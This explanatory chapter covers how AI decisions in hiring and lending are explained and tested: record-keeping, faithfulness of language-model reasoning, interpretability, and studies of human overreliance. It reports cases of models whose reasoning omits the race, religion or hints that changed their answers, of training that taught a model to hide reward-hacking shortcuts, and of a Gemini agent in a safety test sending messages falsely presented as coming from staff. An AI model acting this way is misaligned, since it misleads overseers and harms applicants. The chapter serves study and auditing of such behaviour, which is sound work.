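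Amsterdam controlled its whole system, but many organisations share control with others. For example, a credit agency may supply a score, a software company may run the model, and a bank may set the threshold. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Its logs may record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model ran or what thresholds applied. If the supplier has since replaced the model, reconstructing the decision may be impossible.

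Before the system goes into use, a reviewer should ask who will keep the inputs, model version and threshold for each decision, and for how long. The organisation can then write those duties into its supplier contracts, along with a right for reviewers to see the records.

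## What changes when the system is a language model?

The supplier in such a contract may sell access to a *language model*, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. An employer can give the model a job description and a CV and ask whether to interview the candidate. The model can also explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than a chart of attributions. But these explanations often leave out facts that changed the decision.

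### Why the older methods fit poorly

A loan application has perhaps 30 inputs with fixed meanings, whereas a CV has several hundred words whose meanings depend on one another. SHAP measures the effect of each input relative to a reference, but there is no obvious "average CV" to use. Removing words one at a time leaves broken sentences unlike the model's usual input, and removing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Even a correct attribution may be useless, since a candidate learns very little from being told that the word "managed" raised their score by 0.02.

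Attributions also need a single score to divide up. A yes/no answer has one, because the model calculates a probability for each possible next word, but a page of advice or a series of actions does not. Many systems choose words partly at random, so the same CV can get a yes on one run and a no on the next.

### Reasoning before the answer, justification after it

If a language model writes its justification after its answer, the justification can't have influenced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces its justifications by the same process as its predictions, without access to information about how that process worked. After a model rejects an applicant, "limited management experience" is a likely reason for it to give, whether or not experience affected the decision.

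*Chain-of-thought reasoning* is text the model writes before its answer. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to write a lot of this text. Each word of the reasoning becomes an input to everything the model writes after it, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the model still has the whole CV as an input when it writes the answer, so something the reasoning never mentions can influence the decision too.

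Users often don't see either kind of text in its original form. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

Researchers can test a model's justification by changing the input it refers to. Suppose the model writes that it would have recommended an interview if the candidate had two more years of experience. The researcher adds two years to the CV and runs the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts such a statement as faithful only if the change alters the decision. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses another test, in which people read an explanation and then guess the model's answer to a slightly different question.

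### Testing a model that screens CVs

These tests check what an explanation contains. To find out what it omits, researchers change one fact in the input and see whether the decision changes. For a CV, the steps are:

1. Make two copies that differ only in the candidate's name, for example a name more common among white Americans and one more common among Black Americans.
2. Run the model on both copies and save its reasoning.
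3. Repeat this with many CVs and compare the interview rates.
4. Where the two decisions differ, check whether the reasoning cites the name or what it suggests about the candidate.

Suppose an employer does this with 1,000 CVs and gets these invented results:

| | Interview with name B | Reject with name B |
|---|---|---|
| **Interview with name A** | 400 | 50 |
| **Reject with name A** | 20 | 530 |

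The model recommends interviews for 45 percent of candidates with name A and 42 percent with name B. Changing the name changed its decision on 70 CVs, 50 in favor of name A and 20 in favor of name B. If the name made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The name therefore matters, but no single changed decision proves it, because the model might have changed its answer on a second run with the same name. Around 40 of the 70 changes could be random, and an accurate explanation of those would not mention the name.

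In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this kind of test with real CVs from information technology and told every model not to discriminate. With simple instructions, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences favored Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

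In one setting, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 CVs on which its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found none where its reasoning acknowledged either. Some of those changes may have been random, but randomness wouldn't explain the overall gap. An employer who read the reasoning to check for discrimination would have found only ordinary comments about qualifications.

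These models are no longer current, and their successors may behave differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models, each on more than 24,000 pairs of applications. OpenAI's 2023 model favored white candidates by 2.1 points, its 2024 model favored Black candidates by 0.6 points, and its 2026 model showed no gap. That is encouraging, but an employer needs to test each new version with its own instructions, since Karvonen and Marks got very different results from the same model when they changed the context.

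### Finding factors that nobody thought to test

A reviewer may think to test whether applicants' names affect decisions, but not whether the formality of their writing does. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such factors. One language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might matter. For each factor, their program then makes pairs of applications that differ in that factor and runs the model under test on both. It reports the factor if the decisions differ by more than chance would explain and the tested model's reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

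One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its reasoning for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, but its reasoning for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

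The rejected applicant would have seen a sensible reason about debt and no sign of discrimination, because the problem shows only when someone compares the two applications.

The search also found factors that earlier studies of the same tasks had not covered. Some models approved more loans for applicants who wrote formally or seemed fluent in English, without citing either as a reason. Whether this is unfair depends on the loan and on who tends to write less formally.

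To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favor particular factors and hide that it was doing so. The program detected 85 percent of these hidden preferences. It can still miss a factor that the first model never suggests, and it can misread reasoning that cites a proxy, such as a hobby associated with one group, because it looks for the factor itself.

A model that reasons more openly doesn't necessarily make fairer decisions. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed one factor related to race in 67.5 percent of its initial responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok's decisions shifted with some of the demographic factors it discussed. A reviewer can at least use such reasoning to decide what to test.

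### How often does reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Researchers have run many similar tests with exam questions, where they can tell when a hint changes the answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

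In early tests, language models rarely mentioned the hints they followed. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) gave the hint by marking an answer with a black square. The best non-reasoning model mentioned the square in 3 percent of the cases where it followed the hint, and three reasoning models did so in 17 to 35 percent. Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic used six kinds of hint and reported rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

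Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and larger models were not reliably better. The type of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
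| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The answer appears in the question's hidden data | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1's rate in Young's experiment was 74.8 percent, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the supplier may have updated the model, and that the two experiments judged acknowledgment differently. Judging Young's transcripts a second way raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 percent. An employer therefore cannot learn from any single figure how often a model's reasoning will omit something important about a CV.

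By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5 percent of cases and in the final answer in about 28.6 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in the reasoning in 93 percent of cases and never in the final answer. A candidate who receives only the final answer could therefore miss a factor that the employer can see in the reasoning.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

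Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful about what it does include. A short text can't cover everything that happened in a large network. They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. One replaces the whole text with three dots, and if the answer changes, the reasoning was influencing it. Under another test, more than half of the failed texts from some models qualified as faithful.

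The researchers also ran the same questions many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the hint was close to 90 percent for one model but below 50 percent for two others. With hidden data or black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

The distinction matters to researchers, who should not dismiss all written reasoning because some of it leaves out a hint, but it helps a rejected candidate much less. If each attempt had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts would have an 89 percent chance of mentioning it at least once. But the candidate gets only one explanation, which would have an 87 percent chance of leaving it out.

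*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests disclosure differently, by inserting text into the model's reasoning, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer. The paper reports that the inserted text influences the model's output, but the model doesn't disclose this. So even when reasoning affects an answer, a justification written afterwards may misreport how.

### Training can hide the evidence

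Developers who penalize bad reasoning to improve a model can teach it to leave things out. To estimate this effect, Google analyzed a small training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, passage quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). The model sometimes took shortcuts, scoring well on a task without doing it properly. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

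Over the same run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. If the shortcuts themselves rose by the same proportion, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Google did not release a model from the small run.

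An employer could cause the same problem by penalizing a screening model whenever its reasoning mentions gender. Gender might then continue to affect the model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a safer training target. It changes the inputs to test what affects the model's answer, then trains the model to give explanations that match the results.

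Future models may also put less of their reasoning into words, and people can't check reasoning that a model never writes down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique that works outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

### Looking inside the model

*Interpretability* research examines the numbers inside a network instead of the text it writes. Karvonen and Marks used it to study how their CV-screening models represented race and gender. Their method resembles the concept-vector method used for stripes and zebras. They gave each model texts that differed in the race or gender of the person described and recorded the numbers in each layer. For race and for gender, they then took the difference between the two groups' averages and rescaled it to get a direction associated with that attribute.

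They then altered the models so that neither direction could distinguish one candidate from another. For a single direction, the change is

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u - b)\,u,$$

where $v$ is the list of numbers in a layer, $u$ is the direction, with length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose that $v \cdot u$ averages 3 for texts about white people and −1 for texts about Black people, so that the midpoint is 1. If a CV has a value of 2.6, the formula changes it to 1, and it does the same for every other CV. The rest of $v$ stays as it was.

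With realistic details about the company, Mistral Small 24B had favored Black candidates by 11 points. The alteration reduced this gap to nearly zero. Across all the models and settings, the remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and never above 2.5. The alteration also worked when the CVs contained no names and the only clue to race was a college alumni group, such as one for Morehouse College, whose students are mostly Black.

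This is much stronger evidence than a model's own account, because changing the internal numbers changed the decisions. But the directions may carry information besides race and gender. Altering them lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

The method is of little direct use to a candidate or a recruiter. Like the test for stripes, it needs access to the model's internals and covers only what someone chose to look for. The companies behind Claude and GPT don't give their customers that access, so Karvonen and Marks could alter only open models. They also compared only Black candidates with white candidates, and men with women. A company could run the analysis and publish the result, but the candidate would have to trust the company or an auditor to do it properly. The result would also describe the model's general behavior, not explain why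 one person was rejected.

### Do fluent explanations persuade people of wrong answers?

Most people have only the model's written explanation to rely on. Palod and colleagues tested how well that explanation helps people judge answers they can't check themselves. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed each of them eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry. DeepSeek-R1 had answered half of the problems correctly. There were five groups of about 25 people, and each group saw the answers in a different format.

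| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept both right and wrong answers. The table supports this only partly. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than those who saw no explanation, but no more wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Arguments for and against gave the best result on wrong answers, but each figure in the last column comes from about 100 judgments, so chance could explain all the differences in that column.

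The ratings are more worrying, because in 83 percent of cases people found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent for the full reasoning. But a different model wrote the argument afterwards, so it couldn't describe how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers, although only half of all the answers were right.

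Palod and colleagues also summarize two earlier studies. In 2025 Kim and others found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Steyvers and others found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. Sources may help by giving people somewhere to look, as heat maps helped the factory workers who inspected circuit boards.

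*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something. With explanations from a language model, their accuracy was 29 percent higher and their confidence was 25 percent higher. But accuracy could have risen because people followed explanations that were mostly right.

### What an agent's records can show

An *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, opening files or sending emails. A hiring agent might report that it compared all 200 candidates when the software's log shows that it opened only 40 CVs. The log doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, provided that the agent can't edit it.

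IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a safety test in which logs recorded 36,411 requests by Gemini agents in three hours, along with 487 messages. Some of the messages were falsely presented as coming from staff or engineers, so someone who had only the messages would have been misled about who was making the requests.

A log records what the agent did but not why. If a hiring agent opened a candidate's social media page and then rejected them, the log doesn't show whether the page affected the decision. To find out, the employer has to run the agent again with the page changed or removed, several times if its answers vary. The employer therefore needs a copy of the page as well as the usual records of the inputs and model version.

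## How should explanations be designed and tested before use?

Good records let someone reconstruct a decision later, but staff and applicants need an explanation they can use at the time. A designer can start from the decision each person has to make and work through four questions:

1. Who will use the explanation, and what will they decide with it?
2. What do they need to know to decide well?
3. Which method answers those questions?
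4. What test result would count as success?

To answer the second question, the designer can ask users directly. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) includes a checklist of things users may want to know, such as why the AI did not make some other decision, or what it would have done if something had been different.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) matched users' questions about loans to explanation methods. SHAP or the path through a decision tree answers "why?", and a counterfactual search answers "why not?". For "what if?", the user changes an input and reruns the model. A partial dependence plot shows how an input affects scores in general. None of these methods answers "how sure?", which requires a record of how often similar predictions were right.

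The fourth question is easier to answer if the designer knows how much an explanation could help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) point out in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from a case file and a prediction adds no information to them. A perfectly rational officer with the whole file would therefore learn nothing from the explanation. Explanations can help real officers only because people don't use everything in the file.

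The information in applicants' files limits how much an explanation drawn from them can help. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 from each borrower who repays and loses $5,000 on each one who defaults, and that 10 of every 100 applicants would default. Approving everyone earns 90 × $1,000 − 10 × $5,000 = $40,000. Suppose the best possible use of the files would turn away four defaulters and four good borrowers, which earns 86 × $1,000 − 6 × $5,000 = $56,000. If officers already earn $54,000 with the AI's advice alone, an explanation drawn from the same files can add at most $2,000 per 100 applicants. The lender might gain more by spending on better data.

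### Two screens for one refusal

The applicant with a stable income, a recent default and a long residence scored 50, but the lender required 65. The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the AI's advice to refuse. The applicant has to decide whether to correct a record, contest the refusal or apply again later.

| Question | Loan officer's screen | Applicant's screen |
|---|---|---|
| What facts did the model use? | Income, default and residence, each next to the document it came from | The same three facts, each with a button to report a mistake |
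| Why this score? | 30 to start, +30 for income, −20 for the default, +10 for income and residence together | The same sum, written out in words |
| Why not approve? | The default alone keeps the score below 65 | "Without the default, you would have scored 70 and we would have approved the loan" |
| How sure is the prediction? | 12 of 40 past borrowers with this profile failed to repay | Left out |
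| What can I do now? | Approve, refuse or ask for more documents, and give a reason | The date when the default stops counting as recent, and how to ask for a review by a person |

The officer's screen shows past outcomes because the officer has to judge whether the advice is right and can't do that from the points alone. It shows them as a total so that the officer doesn't see other borrowers' files. The applicant's screen omits past outcomes because they don't help with any decision the applicant has to make, but the lender should supply them on request.

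If the default belongs to someone else with the same name, the officer can see that the date of birth on the default record doesn't match. The applicant knows they never defaulted and can report the mistake without understanding the model.

Success also means something different for each screen. The officer's screen works if officers override more of the wrong advice without overriding more of the right advice. To test the applicant's screen, the lender could give volunteers invented files, some with a false entry, and count how many false entries they report. Volunteers with correct files should be able to say what would change the result. Fewer complaints would not show that the screen works, because an uninformative explanation can also reassure people.

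### Making people think before they accept advice

Designers have tried to reduce overreliance with *cognitive forcing*, interrupting people so that they think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing its advice, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds. Others saw the advice and explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's stated confidence.

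When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its advice with an explanation followed that advice 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent with forcing. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 percent to 27 percent with forcing, but people with no AI found it 49 percent of the time.

Forcing did not improve accuracy across all the meals (57 percent against 56). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) explains that forcing also made people follow correct advice less often. People found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

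The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether asking for a first answer works better than a delay. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. Raees and Papangelis also list uncertainty displays among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance.

Forcing designs may also fail with harder decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations.

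### Explanations on request

A study by He and colleagues tested explanations on request with 306 people, who judged ten loan applications. Everyone gave a first answer, saw advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and could then change their answer. One group got only the advice, while the others could also explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a chatbot with set questions, or a chatbot run by a language model.

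| | Advice only | Dashboard | Set-question chatbot | Language-model chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Kept a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time for the whole session | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the fall in the third row is too large for that. People who had found the right answer gave it up far more often when they could explore explanations. So asking for people's own judgment first doesn't protect them if a persuasive explanation follows. A fourth version, which steered the conversation towards the facts the participant had considered most important, did little better, and people kept 26 percent of their right answers.

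A lender could keep AI advice from swaying its staff by collecting their judgments and the AI's separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared explained advice with a method that collects independent judgments from people and the AI, then breaks ties when they disagree. The independent method was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. With dermatologists, it raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, while adding explanations to the AI's advice brought no improvement. The extra judgments take staff time, so the method suits decisions where the harm from a mistake would far outweigh the time spent on a second opinion.

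### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes that systems should stop recommending answers and instead give evidence for and against the answers the user wants to consider. For our applicant, the officer would see that a stable income and long residence count in favour of approval and a recent default counts against it, but would not get a score or advice.

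The results so far are mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that, compared with ordinary recommendations, this approach improved accuracy and reduced overreliance but slightly increased underreliance. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and participants made little use of the evidence.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people demand before saying yes. Their measures come from signal detection theory:

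$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)].$$

$H$ is the share of real cases a person detects, $F$ is the share of non-cases they wrongly flag as real, and $Z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. $d'$ measures how well the person tells real cases from non-cases, and $c$ measures how much evidence they require before flagging a case as real.

Suppose one loan officer refuses 70 percent of the applicants who would default and 10 percent of those who would repay, while another refuses 90 percent of the defaulters and 30 percent of the repayers. If half the applicants would default, both officers are right 80 percent of the time, so an accuracy test would not reveal that the second refuses three times as many good borrowers. Both also have a $d'$ of 1.81, but $c$ differs, at +0.38 for the first officer and −0.38 for the second.

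In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy was about the same in every group, including the group without AI. Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people demanded, by 0.19 alone and by 0.34 with explanations. Knowing more about the task made people better at it but didn't prevent this shift. People who explored evidence without a recommendation had an estimated shift of 0.09 in the same direction, which was not significant, so the advantage over plain recommendations may be small. They also took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

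### Making advice cheap to check

*AI Watchdog* also describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This fits the success of heat maps in the factory experiment.

If an AI is right 95 percent of the time and each check takes three minutes, finding one error takes about an hour. If the officer's screen shows the default record next to the applicant's date of birth and a check takes 20 seconds, finding one error takes less than seven minutes. Faster checks only help with errors that the documents can reveal, not with a badly chosen penalty.

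On this evidence, easy checks are the best place to start because they save the officer effort. Cognitive forcing adds effort, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse. But most of the evidence comes from volunteers working on short tasks, so a lender still has to test its own screen.

### Three levels of testing

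*Position* (2026) describes three standard levels of testing. *Functionally grounded* tests are automatic measures, such as faithfulness scores, that need no people. *Human-grounded* tests give lay people a simplified task, often guessing what the model will predict. *Application-grounded* tests have experts do the real task. Automatic tests are the cheapest, but a good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next.

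Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether automatic measures of an explanation reflect how well it helps people predict an AI's answers. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted that stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted the map so that only part of it covered the stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

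| Share of the highlighted stretch that was correct | Predictions that matched the AI |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

An explanation method that improved from 55 to 70 percent correct would look much better on an automatic test but would have made almost no difference to these participants. Even when the heat map was perfect, many participants scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern that the AI used. Faithfulness is still worth testing, since nobody did well with the worst maps, but it was not enough on its own.

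Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic measures, such as how few inputs change, with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations. The correlations were generally weak and varied between datasets, and combining more measures didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations. The result is still informative because a measure has to correlate strongly with people's judgments to replace them.

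Results from simplified tasks are also an unreliable guide to real decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photos of meals with either similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognized as an explanation. People who had to guess the AI's answer preferred and trusted the similar meals more, while a separate group who had to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's help preferred the list. A designer who ran only the guessing task and chose based on users' preferences would have picked the explanation that people liked less when making the decision themselves.

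Results sometimes carry over from one group of people to another. Heat maps of circuit boards helped people recruited online almost as much as they helped factory workers. *Position* recommends establishing this for each task, and using an automatic score to choose between explanations only after showing that it predicts how well people do that task.

### Why ratings are a poor measure of success

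In the same experiment on fat content, people noticed more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals than when they saw a list of ingredients, even though they preferred and trusted the list. A company that asked its users which version they liked would have picked the list, and its users would have noticed fewer errors.

Trust is especially hard to interpret because more of it isn't always better. If a model is unreliable, a good explanation should lower people's trust in it, so rating explanations by trust can favor misleading ones. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

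People also can't easily tell whether they have understood. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with accurate predictions only when the heat maps were completely correct. Users of a real system don't know how correct its explanations are, so they can't know whether to trust their sense of understanding.

Ratings can still show whether staff find a screen so annoying that they will avoid it. A lender should collect ratings for that purpose but measure success by the decisions people make.

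### A test protocol

Suppose the lender wants to know whether to give officers the new screen. A sound test would work like this:

1. *Compare it with advice alone.* One group gets the AI's advice and the explanation, and another gets only the advice. A third group without AI shows whether the advice itself helps. Comparing explained advice only with no help would credit the explanation with the benefit of the advice.
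2. *Include wrong advice at a realistic rate.* If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, an officer who judges 40 cases should see about two errors. Draw them from a large pool, so that the result doesn't depend on a handful of unusual cases. A separate test with more errors gives faster results but may make people more alert than they would be at work.
3. *Give every condition the same number of cases.* The parole study shows what can go wrong, since unequal numbers made its chart appear to reduce bias.
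4. *Report right and wrong advice separately, and for each group of applicants.* An explanation could help officers catch errors about men and miss errors about women. The lender needs enough cases in each group to see this.
5. *Register the plan in advance.* Publish the main measure, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people before collecting any data, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards.

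The registered plan should also state how large a loss the lender would accept. Without that limit, the lender could easily report "no significant difference" as if it meant "no harm". Baer and colleagues set a limit of 10 percentage points and tested whether they could rule out a loss that big. For heat maps that were 85 percent correct, they could neither show a loss nor rule one out, so they reported the comparison as inconclusive.

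### How many participants?

In Haag's meta-analysis, adding explanations to AI advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations on average. To detect an effect of size $d$ by comparing two equal groups, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

people. Here $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and $1-\beta$ is the chance of detecting a real one. With the usual choices of 5 and 80 percent, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, so

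$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.09^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{0.0081} \approx 1{,}940.$$

The test needs nearly 3,900 people in total. If the true effect is 0.05, as in the studies with a low risk of bias, the test needs about 12,600.

Most experiments are far smaller. The study by He and colleagues had about 61 people per group, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.5. Its accuracy results therefore don't rule out a gain of 0.09, but the study is strong evidence that people gave up more right answers.

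Few lenders have 3,900 loan officers, and a gain of roughly one correct decision in 100 may not justify the cost of the screen. The lender can decide in advance on the smallest gain worth having. If that is 0.3, it needs about 175 people per group. It can also have each officer use both screens, in random order and with different cases. This removes much of the variation between officers, but what an officer learns from one screen may affect how they use the other.

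If the main aim is to catch errors, the lender can measure the share of wrong advice that officers override. To detect a rise in that share from 40 to 50 percent, each group needs about 385 decisions on wrong advice. If each officer sees two pieces of wrong advice, each group needs somewhat more than 193 officers, because decisions by the same officer tend to be alike.

### After release

A test that takes an afternoon can't show how people will use a screen after a year. When Benk and Miller's participants got recommendations, with or without explanations, they demanded less evidence in the last ten puzzles than in the first ten. Among loan officers who see mostly correct advice every day, the demand for evidence could fall much more.

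The lender should therefore keep recording the AI's advice, the officer's decision and, where possible, whether the borrower repaid, and compare the results between groups of applicants. If officers give a first answer before seeing the advice, the lender should record that too, to show whether the advice changed their minds. Real errors may take years to discover, so the lender could also add a few invented applications with known mistakes each month, after telling staff. If officers catch fewer of these mistakes than they did in the original test, the lender should change the screen or go back to the old one. It should repeat the test whenever it replaces the model, since officers may have learned to look for errors that the new model doesn't make.
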